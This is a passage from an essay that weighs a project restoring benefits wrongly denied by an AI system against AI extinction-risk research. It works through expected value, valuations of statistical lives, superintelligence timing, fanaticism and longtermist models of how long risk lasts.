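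Lost work raises the same problem on a much larger scale. Another expert imagined 200 graphic designers who earn $50,000 a year and are out of work for a year because of AI. Together they would lose $10 million, even if everyone else gained. The expert assumed that AI caused these losses, but in a real economy employers also cut jobs because of interest rates, falling demand or earlier overhiring, and many of the people affected are applicants who were never hired. A fall in employment after the spread of AI is a reason to investigate, but the timing alone cannot show how many jobs AI eliminated.

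The effect of remedies is often the least certain part of assessing a harm. The expert who was sure that discrimination would cause at least substantial harm by 2030 still put the chance at 80 percent with bias audits, better training data and human oversight. The expert reasoned that companies would apply such measures unevenly and that regulators might not enforce them. In another example, AlgorithmWatch found the chatbot safeguards against election misinformation ineffective.

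A real version of Project A would face all three kinds of doubt. Suppose the board is 95 percent sure that the 50,000 people were entitled to the benefits they lost. Assuming they were, the board is 90 percent sure that the AI system was responsible, rather than some other fault in the agency's procedures. Assuming the system was responsible, the board is 70 percent sure that correcting it would get people their money.

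0.95 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.5985

On these figures, the board should expect to help about 30,000 people instead of 50,000. The second doubt matters only because this version of the project works by correcting the AI system. If the fund paid the missing benefits itself, it would not need to know whether a computer or an official had made the mistake.

The board could also reduce these doubts fairly cheaply by checking a sample of files and trying the remedy in one office before spending the rest of the money, but it could not do the same for Project B. Ordinary uncertainty might halve the value of Project A, while the true effect of Project B could easily be a thousand times smaller or larger than the board had assumed.

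## Weighing by expected value when only people alive now count

Even with future generations left out, expected value favours Project B by a wide margin on the invented figures.

Project A: 50,000 people × 0.5 = 25,000 life-years

Project B: 8.2 billion people × 1/1,000,000 = 8,200 expected lives

8,200 × 40 years = 328,000 life-years

Project B saves about 13 times as many expected life-years per dollar, at roughly $300 per life-year against $4,000 for Project A. But it has only a one-in-a-million chance of saving anyone, because in every other case extinction either happens anyway or would not have happened even without the project.

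The two projects come out equal when Project B also yields 25,000 life-years.

25,000 ÷ (8.2 billion × 40) = about 1 in 13 million

If the $100 million lowers the chance of extinction by less than the break-even point, Project A is better. The other inputs matter less. If people had 30 years left on average instead of 40, Project B would still yield 246,000 life-years. If Project A helped only 30,000 people, as a more doubtful board might expect, the break-even point would move to about 1 in 22 million.

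### The number nobody can measure

Expected value averages over uncertainty about the change in probability, so a project that will probably do nothing can still rank first. Suppose the board thinks there is a 90 percent chance that Project B does nothing and a 10 percent chance that it works as described. The average effect is then 1 in 10 million, which gives 32,800 life-years, and Project B still ranks first, narrowly.

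Now suppose the board gives equal credence to three possible cuts in risk: one in a thousand, one in a million and one in a billion. The average is about 1 in 3,000, over 300 times the middle guess, and almost all of it comes from the largest cut. The board should therefore ask whether a cut that large deserves serious credence, since $100 million would be an astonishingly low price for it.

Safety work could also increase existential risk. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) points out that selfish developers who value their own survival should accept bigger risks than would be good for humanity, so giving them better safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk. They might launch a dangerous system sooner. If Project B were as likely to raise the risk as to lower it by the same amount, its expected value would be zero.

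### What governments pay to prevent a death

Project B costs about $12,000 per expected life saved, far less than rich governments routinely spend to prevent a death. They judge such spending by the value of a statistical life, which is the total that people would pay for small reductions in risk that together prevent one expected death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000, the value of a statistical life is $10 million.

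Economists estimate these amounts by asking people, or by looking at what people spend on smoke alarms and how much extra workers earn in dangerous jobs. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million. Richer people will pay more for safety, so using each country's own figure would make deaths in rich countries count for more. Counting life-years, as the funding choice does, avoids this.

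Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply the method to the US government. They consider catastrophes that kill at least 5 billion people, and propose a package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. It includes prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new germs, arms control and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the chance of such a catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. The rest is arithmetic:

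1. A catastrophe that killed 5 billion of fewer than 9 billion people would give each American at least a five-in-nine chance of dying. Lowering its probability by 0.1 points therefore saves at least 181,500 American lives in expectation.
2. At $7 million a life, the bottom of the official range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
3. Government analysts discount later benefits, meaning that they count them for less. At 7 percent a year for ten years, the highest rate they normally use, the total falls to $646 billion.

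About $517 billion of this benefit goes to Americans who are already alive, so the package passes a cost-benefit test even if nobody else counts. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic. With that figure, the $11.8 million value and a 3 percent discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

The result depends heavily on the assumed reduction of 0.1 points, which is Shulman and Thornley's own judgement. They ask the reader to imagine a large set of worlds that match the evidence about ours, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. On their cautious inputs, the package stops being worthwhile if the true reduction is below about 0.06 points. The result also depends on the value placed on a healthy year of life. At $100,000, the benefit is only $412 billion. At $50,000, a threshold that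 American researchers often cite for medical treatments, the package as a whole would not be worth its cost. Shulman and Thornley consider that threshold arbitrary and out of date, and think many of the individual measures would pass it anyway.

The result also provides little evidence about AI in particular, since AI safety and governance make up at most $10 billion of the package. The pandemic measures have independent support, because COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and preventing even a few such pandemics would pay for the measures. The AI measures have no similar record of past disasters to support them.

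### Jones's estimate for AI alone

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) compares AI with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4 percent of gross domestic product (GDP) in response to a disease with a mortality rate of roughly 0.3 percent. Many experts think AI is at least that dangerous. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per person.

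Jones builds a model in which people divide their income between consumption and safety. In the baseline case, AI has a 1 percent chance of causing extinction after ten years. Safety spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The model gives no weight to future generations, yet the best level of spending is 15.8 percent of GDP every year, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent.

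Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different inputs. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. In a third of the simulations it was zero, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it.

These percentages look too high. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person, more than the $100,000 it would be worth paying to remove the entire risk, and would remove only a third of it. The model seems to count only one of the ten years of spending. With all ten counted, the baseline assumptions would justify no spending, since even the first dollar would buy only about 40 cents' worth of safety.

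The simpler argument from the value of life still holds if safety spending is more effective than the baseline assumes. Spending one percent of GDP for ten years costs about $8,500 per person. Before discounting, that is worth paying if it lowers each person's risk of death by about 0.09 percentage points, less than a tenth of the baseline risk. Jones told Gilson (2026), who writes for Stanford's business school, that he could not say exactly what the right number was.

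The answer also depends on how much people discount the future. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) argues that a higher risk of extinction makes people more impatient, and so less willing to invest in preventing it. Someone who expects one catastrophe to kill them has less reason to pay for protection against another. This may help explain why societies spend so little on reducing these risks, but it is a poor reason for a government to spend little, because a government may be able to reduce several risks together.

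Each set of assumptions implies a figure for Project B. The figures in the table are calculated as if $100 million buys a proportionate share of Shulman and Thornley's risk reduction, and as if it is the first money spent in Jones's baseline, where annual US GDP is about $29 trillion.

| Assumption | Fall in probability for $100 million | Expected life-years | Better project |
|---|---|---|---|
| The invented example | 1 in 1 million | 328,000 | B |
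| Shulman and Thornley, cautious estimate | 1 in 4 million | 50,000 | B |
| Break-even point | 1 in 13 million | 25,000 | Equal |
| Jones, baseline | 1 in 84 million | 3,900 | A |

The second row counts 5 billion deaths, the minimum in that paper, and the other rows count 8.2 billion. The two published assumptions fall on opposite sides of the break-even point, and neither is a measurement. Two boards that agree to count only living people and maximise expected value could therefore still choose different projects.

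### The people who die while AI is delayed

These calculations leave out the benefits of AI, which would come too late for some people if AI were delayed. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of people who already exist, though he has done much to draw attention to future generations. Because about 170,000 people die every day, he compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and rejects the usual comparison with Russian roulette.

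The simplest version of the argument assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With it, medicine might keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If p is the probability that launching superintelligence kills everyone at once, launching it raises life expectancy when:

(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

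This is true for any p below about 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 percent.

Those limits apply to a choice between launching now and never launching. If safety research continues during a delay, waiting makes the launch safer, but more people die in the meantime. The next table gives optimal waiting times for some of the cases in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, before any discounting. Each yearly fall in risk is a share of the remaining risk, so a 10 percent fall lowers a 50 percent risk to 45 percent.

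| Yearly fall in risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No wait | No wait | No wait |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

Waits are short when research is very fast, because the risk soon becomes low, or very slow, because waiting barely lowers it. Even after the 9.4-year wait, launching has about a 19 percent chance of killing everyone. With discounting, the best choice is more cautious. If the risk is 50 percent and research makes no progress, a discount rate of 3 percent a year changes the best choice from launching at once to never launching.

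Bostrom suggests moving quickly until very powerful AI exists, then pausing briefly before deploying it widely, because researchers will learn most once they can test the real system. He warns that a badly designed pause could push development into secret programmes or less cooperative countries. He adds that the models do not support any particular policy by themselves.

Earlier work in economics supports a similar conclusion. Jones reports that in the model from his 2024 paper, *The AI Dilemma*, people should accept fairly large risks from AI if it also reduces ordinary mortality. Houlden's extension of the model allows the economy to grow without advanced AI, which weakens the case for taking such risks.

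### Replies to Bostrom

The waiting times assume that one person in 40 dies every year, whatever their age, which gives people an average of 40 more years to live. That would be about 205 million deaths a year, but the actual rate of 170,000 a day comes to only 62 million. Deaths are concentrated in old age, so far fewer people would die during a delay of a year or two than the model implies, and the best waits should be longer.

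DaystarEld, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, objects that Bostrom never estimates how likely medicine is to greatly extend life without superintelligence. The paper shows that such a breakthrough would justify longer waits, but its main results leave the possibility out. If a 40-year-old has a reasonable chance of benefiting from ordinary progress against ageing, that person has less to gain from gambling on superintelligence.

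Häggström argues in *Full speed ahead!* that the calculation ignores whether living people consent to the risk and leaves out most of what they want. Many of them care about what happens after their own deaths. He thinks few ordinary people would accept even a 1 percent chance of being killed in 2030 in return for living to 1,000.

How much people care about humanity's future is disputed. In the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one side pointed out that governments plan for nuclear waste centuries ahead. The other replied that people are having fewer children and keep choosing cheap fuel despite concern about the climate. This behaviour suggests that people's concern for the future is limited, but not that they have none, and a calculation on behalf of living people should include whatever concern they have.

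Another critic in the LessWrong discussion predicted that people would quote the surgery comparison and forget the disclaimers. Bostrom answered that he would not endorse focusing only on existing people as the correct view, but that it might be part of a more plausible one.

### Why the same premise supports both caution and risk

Spending heavily on safety is compatible with accepting a considerable risk. A patient who needs a dangerous operation can pay for the best surgeon available and go ahead even though the risk remains high.

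The hope of very long lives can make a large gamble look acceptable, but it also makes safety more valuable. If each person who survived the arrival of superintelligence could expect 1,400 more years, every reduction in the danger would be worth 35 times as much. Project B's 8,200 expected lives would be worth about 11.5 million life-years instead of 328,000. The break-even point would move to about 1 in 460 million, and Project B would win even on Jones's baseline assumption.

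The two aims conflict when safety work delays superintelligence. About 0.76 percent of the world's population dies each year. If superintelligence would prevent all those deaths, a one-year pause saves lives on balance only if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about 0.76 percentage points. Suppose a year of research removes a tenth of the danger. The pause would then lower a 20 percent risk by 2 points and save lives on balance, but it would lower a 5 percent risk by only half a point and lead to more deaths than it prevented. If superintelligence would prevent only a tenth of current deaths, however, even the half-point reduction would justify the pause.

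The board should therefore ask whether Project B would slow AI down as well as make it safer. Project B is expected to save 8,200 lives, and about that many people die worldwide every 70 minutes. If superintelligence would end nearly all deaths, delaying it by much more than an hour would lead to more deaths than the project is expected to prevent.

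## Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future

Counting future people increases Project B's lead over Project A from a factor of 13 to a factor of about 40 million. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) assumed that a billion people could live on Earth at any one time for the next billion years. If each lives about a century, that makes 10¹⁶ lives. Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point, or 1 in 100 million, would save 100 million lives in expectation.

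Project B lowers the risk by 1 in a million, so it would save 10 billion expected lives, or a trillion life-years, compared with 25,000 life-years for Project A. The two projects would be equal only if Project B lowered the risk by about 1 in 40 trillion. Project B is now better even under Jones's baseline assumption, under which Project A was better when only living people counted.

Bostrom's figure leaves out space settlement and minds that run on computers. Including both, he estimates at least 10⁵² possible lives. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, quotes Bostrom's conclusion that even if this number has only a 1 percent chance of being right, lowering the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth 100 billion times as much as a billion lives. His figures actually give a result 10 billion times larger. An error of that size in either direction would not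 change the conclusion, which is a good reason to be wary of such sums.

The calculation also assumes that a life that never begins is a loss comparable to a life cut short. Someone who thinks people who never exist lose nothing can reject the whole calculation and count only the living.

Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill defend strong longtermism, which goes further than ordinary longtermism. The philosopher David Thorstad quotes their version in *High risk, low reward*. It holds that in the most important decisions people face today, every option that is near-best overall is also near-best for the far future, and most of its benefits come in the far future.

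The case for prioritizing the far future requires that far more people could live then than live now, and that some action available now would have a predictable and lasting effect. Most actions fail the second condition because their effects fade or become impossible to foresee. Preventing extinction seems to meet it, since extinction is permanent.

### Fanaticism and Pascal's mugging

With 10⁵² future lives, Project A would have a lower expected value than any project that lowered the risk of extinction by more than about 1 in 4 × 10⁴⁹. Nobody could tell a project with an effect this small from one that did nothing. Many people who use expected value for ordinary decisions stop trusting it when the probabilities are this small.

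Fanaticism is the view that, however good a guaranteed outcome is, any nonzero chance of a good enough alternative is better. *Tiny probabilities of great value* illustrates this with a choice between a guaranteed Utopia and a tiny chance of Mega Utopia. A fanatic prefers the gamble if Mega Utopia is good enough.

*In defence of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) gives an example closer to the funding choice. A donor can give $2,000 to a malaria charity, which will certainly save one life, or to speculative research on computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter that may be common in the distant future. The research will almost certainly achieve nothing, but it has a minuscule chance of letting an enormous number of happy minds exist. The research has the higher expected value if that number is large enough.

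A dishonest person could exploit this way of reasoning. In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, an unarmed stranger asks a passer-by for a wallet and promises to use magic to repay its value a thousand times over. The passer-by thinks there is a one in a quadrillion chance that the stranger will keep the promise, and refuses. The stranger then promises more, until handing over the wallet has a higher expected value than keeping it.

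The passer-by could reply that bigger promises are less believable. This reply works only if the probability that the mugger will keep the promise falls at least as fast as the promise grows, and it is hard to explain why it always should.

### The probability of disaster and the probability of preventing it

People sometimes dismiss all concern about extinction from AI as a Pascal's mugging. Price (2024) answers this objection in *Big bang, low bar*. The title summarizes a rule that he and Connelly had used against the *Nature* editorial: the worse the possible outcome, the lower the bar for taking it seriously.

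Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that cold weather could make the seals in its booster rockets fail, but managers overruled them. NASA's management said it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophic failure, while engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed put the actual chance at about 1 in 100.

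An AI catastrophe could kill eight billion people, so Price wants a much lower limit. He suggests the risk of commercial flying, roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper bound. He doesn't say whether this limit would apply to each AI system, each year or each century, which makes a large difference.

The limit is also far more lenient than strict proportion would require. If a 1 in 100,000 risk was acceptable for seven astronauts, keeping expected deaths the same for 8.2 billion people would require a limit of about 1 in 117 trillion. No new technology could meet that standard. Critics might fairly say that such a rule, taken literally, would prohibit almost anything someone could link to a large enough disaster.

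Price grants that this is a reasonable point, but thinks it is not relevant to AI, where the probabilities that people claim are "very far from tiny". He is right about the estimates, since even a 1 percent chance of extinction is 100,000 times his suggested limit. He also concludes that anyone who wants to set the risk aside must be extremely confident that it is negligible, while someone who wants to take it seriously need only show that it might not be. The editors of *Nature* had not shown that the risk was negligible.

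This settles whether governments should take the risk seriously, but not whether the board should fund Project B, which will almost certainly make no difference. Tarsney compares this to voting, where each candidate may have a good chance of winning but one vote has only a tiny chance of deciding the election. Similarly, Christiano's warning could be right and a particular grant could still be almost certain to achieve nothing.

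Project B is still not much like the mugger's offer, because even a million muggers would probably deliver nothing. If 10,000 projects like B each lowered the risk by one in a million, together they would lower it by one percentage point, at a cost of $1 trillion.

### Two arguments for fanaticism

The best-known argument for fanaticism, which Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas develop and Wilkinson also uses, is a chain of options. Each option has a slightly lower chance of success than the one before and a much larger prize. A forum *Summary* of Wilkinson's article multiplies the chance by 0.999999 at each step. With invented prizes, the chain begins like this:

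1. Save 1,000 people for certain.
2. Save 10,000 people with a probability of 0.999999.
3. Save 100,000 people with a probability of 0.999999².

Option 2 seems clearly better than option 1, because it saves ten times as many people and almost never fails. Option 3 is better than option 2 for the same reason. After about 690,000 steps the chance of success is down to half, and after about 13.8 million it is below one in a million. If every option is better than the one before, the last is better than the first, so a tiny chance of saving an unimaginable number of people is better than saving 1,000 for certain. The chain can continue until the chance of success is as close to zero as we like.

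The argument assumes that a large enough increase in the prize always makes up for losing a millionth of the chance of winning it. It also assumes that "better than" is transitive, so if C is better than B and B is better than A, then C is better than A. Anyone who rejects fanaticism must either hold that at some step no increase in the prize would be enough, or accept that "better than" is not always transitive.

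No particular step looks like the place to stop. But people's judgement is reliable only for the early steps, where they can picture the prizes. By the millionth step, the number of people saved has a million digits, and a feeling that saving ten times as many would be much better may be weak evidence that it is.

In *Saving Fanaticism*, Kowalczyk gives an argument that avoids such numbers. A volcano threatens two islands, and the captain of the only rescue boat can head for just one. The boat is certain to reach the small island, which has one person on it. The large island has four people, but the boat can reach it only if the sea is calm, which has a probability of one in three.

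Suppose first that the captain knows the names of the five people but has no idea who is on which island. Each person has a 1 in 5 chance of being on the small one.

Chance of survival if the boat heads for the small island: 1/5 = 3/15

Chance of survival if the boat heads for the large island: 4/5 × 1/3 = 4/15

Heading for the large island gives all five people a better chance, so it seems better. Now suppose the captain learns who is on which island. This doesn't change how many people each choice would save in each kind of weather, so Kowalczyk concludes that the large island is still the better choice. The large island is better however unlikely a calm sea is, as long as enough people live there.

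This argument relies on the assumption that learning who would be saved makes no difference, and the person on the small island might well object to that. It doesn't rely on the claim that people should be neutral about risk, or that small benefits to many people can add up to outweigh a large loss to one. Kowalczyk concludes only that one choice is better, which leaves open whether the captain ought to make it.

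He thinks people can be right to distrust particular gambles even if fanaticism is true. Suppose a reliable expert says a donation has a 1 in 80 quadrillion chance of saving 100 quadrillion lives, which is 1.25 lives in expectation. If the expert's figure could be off by as little as 1 in 100 quadrillion, the true expectation could be anywhere from 0.25 to 2.25 lives. Nobody could then be confident that the donation was better than certainly saving one life. The same problem affects Project B, since an error of one in a million could make it worthless.

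### What it costs to reject fanaticism

The simplest solution, defended by the philosopher Bradley Monton, is to treat very small probabilities as zero. This blocks the mugger's argument and matches how people live, since nobody stays indoors to avoid meteorites. But any cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, and small chances add up, as they would across 10,000 projects like Project B.

The policy also may not apply to Project B. The chance of extinction is substantial with or without the project, and the project changes it only slightly. To reject Project B, the board would have to ignore small changes in probability as well.

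Tarsney shows that a general rule of this kind leads to circular preferences. Suppose, using invented figures, that a wheel has 100 equally likely slots, each holding a large cash prize, and that the player will always accept a 1 percent chance of any loss in exchange for a sure gain. Someone offers to add $1 to every slot and take $100 out of the first. The player accepts, because the dollar is certain and the loss has only a 1 percent chance of mattering. The player then accepts the same offer for each of the other slots in turn. After 100 offers, every slot has gained $100 and lost $100, so the player is back at the start despite preferring each step to the one before. With a lower cut-off, the circle takes more offers to complete but still occurs.

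Another way to avoid fanaticism is to put an upper limit on how good the world can be. This has some intuitive appeal. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, describes a future in which a hundred billion people live free and happy lives on an unspoiled Earth. Hardly anyone would give that up for a 99.9 percent chance of extinction and a 0.1 percent chance of something even better.

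If value has a limit, though, the worth of a good deed depends on how close the world already is to that limit. Wilkinson objects that a choice between two charities could then depend on how well people lived in ancient India, which the choice cannot affect. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his argument also notes that rejecting fanaticism can make decisions depend on extremely small changes in probability that real decision-makers cannot estimate.

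A limit on badness is even harder to accept, because it implies that multiplying the number of people in agony by ten might make the world hardly any worse. But if good has a low limit and bad has none, a tiny chance of vast suffering could make humanity's survival bad in expectation. Limiting value also might not strengthen the case for Project A. If humanity will probably have a wonderful future, the world is likely to end up near the upper limit, where restoring benefits to 50,000 people adds almost nothing.

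Risk aversion seems a more natural reason to choose the safe project. Lara Buchak has developed a theory in which cautious people give extra weight to the worse outcomes of a gamble. When there are only two outcomes, it works like this:

Value of a gamble = value of the worse outcome + r(p) × (value of the better outcome − value of the worse outcome)

Here p is the probability of the better outcome, and r is a function that reflects the person's attitude to risk. If r(p) is p², for example, a one-in-a-million chance of a prize counts as only one in a trillion. A prize a million times larger would make up for this, so this kind of caution means that a tiny chance needs a larger prize to outweigh safer options, but it doesn't rule out fanaticism.

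Risk aversion strengthens the board's case for Project B, which raises the chance of survival from 95 to 95.0001 percent. With r(p) = p², the weight on survival rises by 1.9 in a million, nearly twice the change in probability. If extinction is the worst outcome, cautious people should pay more to avoid it, just as they pay more for insurance.

Richard Pettigrew has pointed out, however, that a long future full of suffering could be worse than extinction, and that sufficiently risk-averse people might then have reason to prefer extinction. Few people would welcome that conclusion, but it shows that risk aversion doesn't automatically favour survival.

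Some donors prefer Project A out of a different kind of caution, because they want to be reasonably sure that their own money did some good. Tarsney replies that people should ultimately care about how well things turn out, no matter who brings it about. A board that prefers Project A for this reason is putting its own record ahead of the result.

### A middle position

Fanaticism has a serious problem of its own, because it implies that a lottery ticket can be better than every prize it could win. In one such lottery, someone tosses a coin until it lands tails, and longer runs of heads win better prizes. If the prizes improve fast enough with each extra head, a fanatic who had just won would swap any prize for a new ticket.

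Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, concludes that both extremes are irrational. People aren't rationally required to accept every long shot with a big enough prize, but it is irrational to always ignore small changes in probability. A range of attitudes between these extremes is rational, so two rational boards could agree on every fact about the two projects and still choose differently.

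Tarsney thinks the range is narrower in practice than it sounds. People are very uncertain about how much good and bad the universe contains, including the lives of past humans and animals and of any distant civilisations. Suppose this uncertainty spans billions of lives. Saving one more life then determines whether a given total is reached only if the rest of the universe falls just short of it, and the chance of that is about one in billions. If a long shot has a higher chance than that of producing a huge gain, it can offer a better chance of reaching every total than saving the one life does. Tarsney holds that any reasonable theory should then rank the long shot higher.

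If 25,000 life-years count as 625 lives of 40 years each, and a billion lives are at stake, Project B needs a chance of success above roughly 1 in 1.6 million to beat Project A. Its chance is just above that. This argument depends on the assumption that value simply adds up across lives, so someone who thinks fairness or rights matter separately will not find it persuasive.

Tarsney's argument also has limits that simple expected value calculations lack. At any moment, a person might unknowingly carry a new germ that could end humanity. With 10⁵² lives at stake, maximizing expected value might require everyone to wear full protective equipment to work. Tarsney's argument allows people to refuse because the chance is so remote.

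### How long the future is likely to last

The enormous figures for the value of survival assume that humanity will last a very long time if it is saved now. David Thorstad, who has written a series of posts on mistakes in these calculations, points out that this assumption fits badly with the belief that the world is very dangerous. If extinction is a serious threat in every century, humanity will probably not last long even if it survives this one.

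In his simplest model, every century of human life has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r, and extinction can happen only at the start of a century. If humanity survives the start of this century, it gets this century's value and has a 1 − r chance of getting the next century's, a (1 − r)² chance of getting the value of the century after that, and so on.

Value of surviving this century = v + v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + … = v/r

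Suppose a project lowers this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r. The chance of survival then rises by fr.

Value of the project = fr × v/r = fv

Because r cancels out, cutting the risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century, whether the initial risk is large or small.

| | Risk of 1% per century | Risk of 20% per century |
|---|---|---|
| Value of surviving this century | 100 centuries | 5 centuries |
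| Effect of cutting this century's risk by a tenth | 1% falls to 0.9% | 20% falls to 18% |
| Rise in the chance of survival | 0.1 points | 2 points |
| Value of the cut | 0.1 centuries | 0.1 centuries |

In the more dangerous world, the same proportional cut in risk is 20 times as likely to prevent extinction, but preventing it gains only a twentieth as much. Removing all of this century's risk would be worth one century of human life, which is a large benefit but far smaller than 10¹⁶ lives.

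Project B lowers the risk by a fixed amount, one in a million, so its value does depend on r. With 8.2 billion people, a century contains 820 billion life-years. If the 5 percent risk in the example recurs every century, surviving this one is worth 20 centuries.

820 billion × 20 × 1/1,000,000 = 16.4 million life-years

That is about 60,000 times less than Bostrom's figures gave, but still 656 times as much as Project A. At a risk of 20 percent per century, the figure falls to 4.1 million life-years. So Thorstad's result removes the astronomical numbers but doesn't change the board's decision, provided that Project B has the promised effect.

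Thorstad then relaxes the assumptions. If each century is better than the last, saving the future is worth more, but a high risk also reduces that value more. When the value of a century grows in proportion to the number of centuries that have passed, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth half a century at a risk of 20 percent and five centuries at 2 percent. Even cutting the risk by a tenth in every future century would be worth only five-ninths of a century if the risk were 20 percent.

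### Whether the danger will pass

People who think both that the risk is high and that reducing it is hugely valuable usually reply that the present is unusually dangerous. On this view, which goes back to the astronomer Carl Sagan, humanity has gained the power to destroy itself before learning to control that power. If humanity survives this "time of perils", the risk will drop and the future could be very long.

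Thorstad agrees that this would restore the high value of preventing extinction, but only if the danger ends soon and the later risk is very low. For a risk of 20 percent per century during the dangerous period, the table gives the value, in centuries of human life, of cutting this century's risk by a tenth.

| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
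| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

He compares this to a person with a 20 percent chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts a weekend, it makes sense to spend heavily on survival. If it lasts a year, the person will almost certainly die anyway and would do better to enjoy the time left.

Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting the danger to end. Humanity may grow wiser, but nobody has explained how it would become wise enough to reduce the risk many times over. Leopold Aschenbrenner has used an economic model to argue that richer societies may spend more on safety, but the risk in that model comes from consumption. Most people who fear extinction blame new technology, and safety research can make that technology more dangerous. Settlements on other planets would protect humanity from asteroids, but perhaps not from a hostile superintelligence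 that could follow people there.

He leaves aside the possibility that AI itself will end the danger, for example by putting civilisation under the control of a system that can manage other risks. That is a large omission when the risk is AI. If the main danger is a single transition to superintelligence, a world that gets through it safely might be much less dangerous afterwards. But it might also face weapons that nobody has thought of yet.

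The idea of a time of perils can affect the board's decision even if the board thinks it is probably wrong. Suppose the board gives only 1 percent credence to the case in which the danger lasts two centuries and the risk then falls to 0.01 percent. That case adds 1.6 centuries to the value of cutting the risk by a tenth, compared with a value of only 0.1 centuries under the constant-risk model. Tarsney makes the same point with much larger numbers: even an extremely small credence in an enormous future can dominate the expected value. But the argument then depends again on a small probability of enormous value, which a board that rejects fanaticism can object to.

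### Improving the future as well as securing it

Even people who care most about the long-term future need not put all their effort into preventing extinction. Bostrom proposed "maxipok", a rule of thumb that people who want to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids an existential catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk* rejects this rule on the grounds that people can also make the long-term future better or worse in less drastic ways.

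In the essay's example, terrorists with advanced biological weapons pose a 1 percent risk of extinction this century. A strong world government would remove that risk, but it would make the whole future 5 percent worse by reducing diversity and increasing authoritarian control. If survival without that government is worth 100 and extinction is worth 0, the expected value is 99 without the government and 95 with it.

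Without the world government: 0.99 × 100 = 99

With the world government: 1 × 95 = 95

Under Maxipok, the world government is the better choice because it lowers existential risk, even though the expected result is worse. The 5 percent loss is permanent but not drastic, so it doesn't count as an existential catastrophe.

Maxipok would work if nearly all possible futures were either close to worthless or close to the best possible, with little in between. Then only the chance of ending up in the good group would matter. The essay considers three reasons to expect this and finds none of them convincing:

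- Societies that survive might all eventually discover what is good and pursue it. But a dictator could know what was good and not care.
- Value might have a low upper limit that most surviving societies would reach. This has the problems already described.
- The best ways of using resources might be so much better than the rest that only they count. Even so, different groups might control different parts of space, and only some of them might use their share well.

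The essay also answers the objection that the effects of anything short of extinction fade with time. It argues that advanced AI could enforce a constitution or a dictatorship indefinitely, because digital systems can copy themselves exactly and check that their goals have not changed. The first groups to settle other star systems might also be able to hold them permanently. According to the essay, such a "lock-in" is at least as likely this century as extinction, though it gives no estimate for either. It recommends work on who controls powerful AI, what rights digital beings should have, and how to divide resources in space.

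Thorstad's model suggests that the safer people think the world is, the more they should favor this kind of work over preventing extinction. In the model, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 0.1 centuries at any level of risk. If the risk is 1 percent per century, the future is worth 99 centuries, so making every future century 1 percent better is worth 0.99 centuries, far more than the cut in risk. If the risk is 20 percent per century, the future is worth only four centuries, so the same improvement is worth 0.04 centuries, less than the cut in risk.

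This makes some work on present injustice a long-term priority. If AI is about to make current institutions permanent, officials' practice of denying people benefits without explanation could become permanent too. A project that won a lasting right to challenge automated decisions might then help people for as long as those institutions lasted. Project A restores benefits to 50,000 people once but wins no such right, so its value for the far future is probably close to zero.

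## Why a certain injustice may outweigh a larger expected loss

An expected-value calculation gives a year of life the same weight regardless of who gains it or who is to blame for its loss. These differences matter in many moral theories, and some of those theories favour Project A even though Project B saves about 13 times as many expected life-years among people alive now.

### Who is worse off, and who is to blame

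The priority view holds that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Suppose a nurse has one painkiller and two patients who would each get an hour's relief from it. One has been in pain for years, and the other sprained an ankle this morning. Adding up welfare gives the nurse no reason to prefer either patient, but the priority view favours the first.

People who depend on welfare payments are mostly poorer than average, so the priority view strengthens the case for Project A. But to rank Project A first on these grounds alone, the board would have to value a year for them more than 13 times as much as a year for the average person. The view also raises the value of Project B, because a child killed by AI would have had a much shorter life than most benefit claimants.

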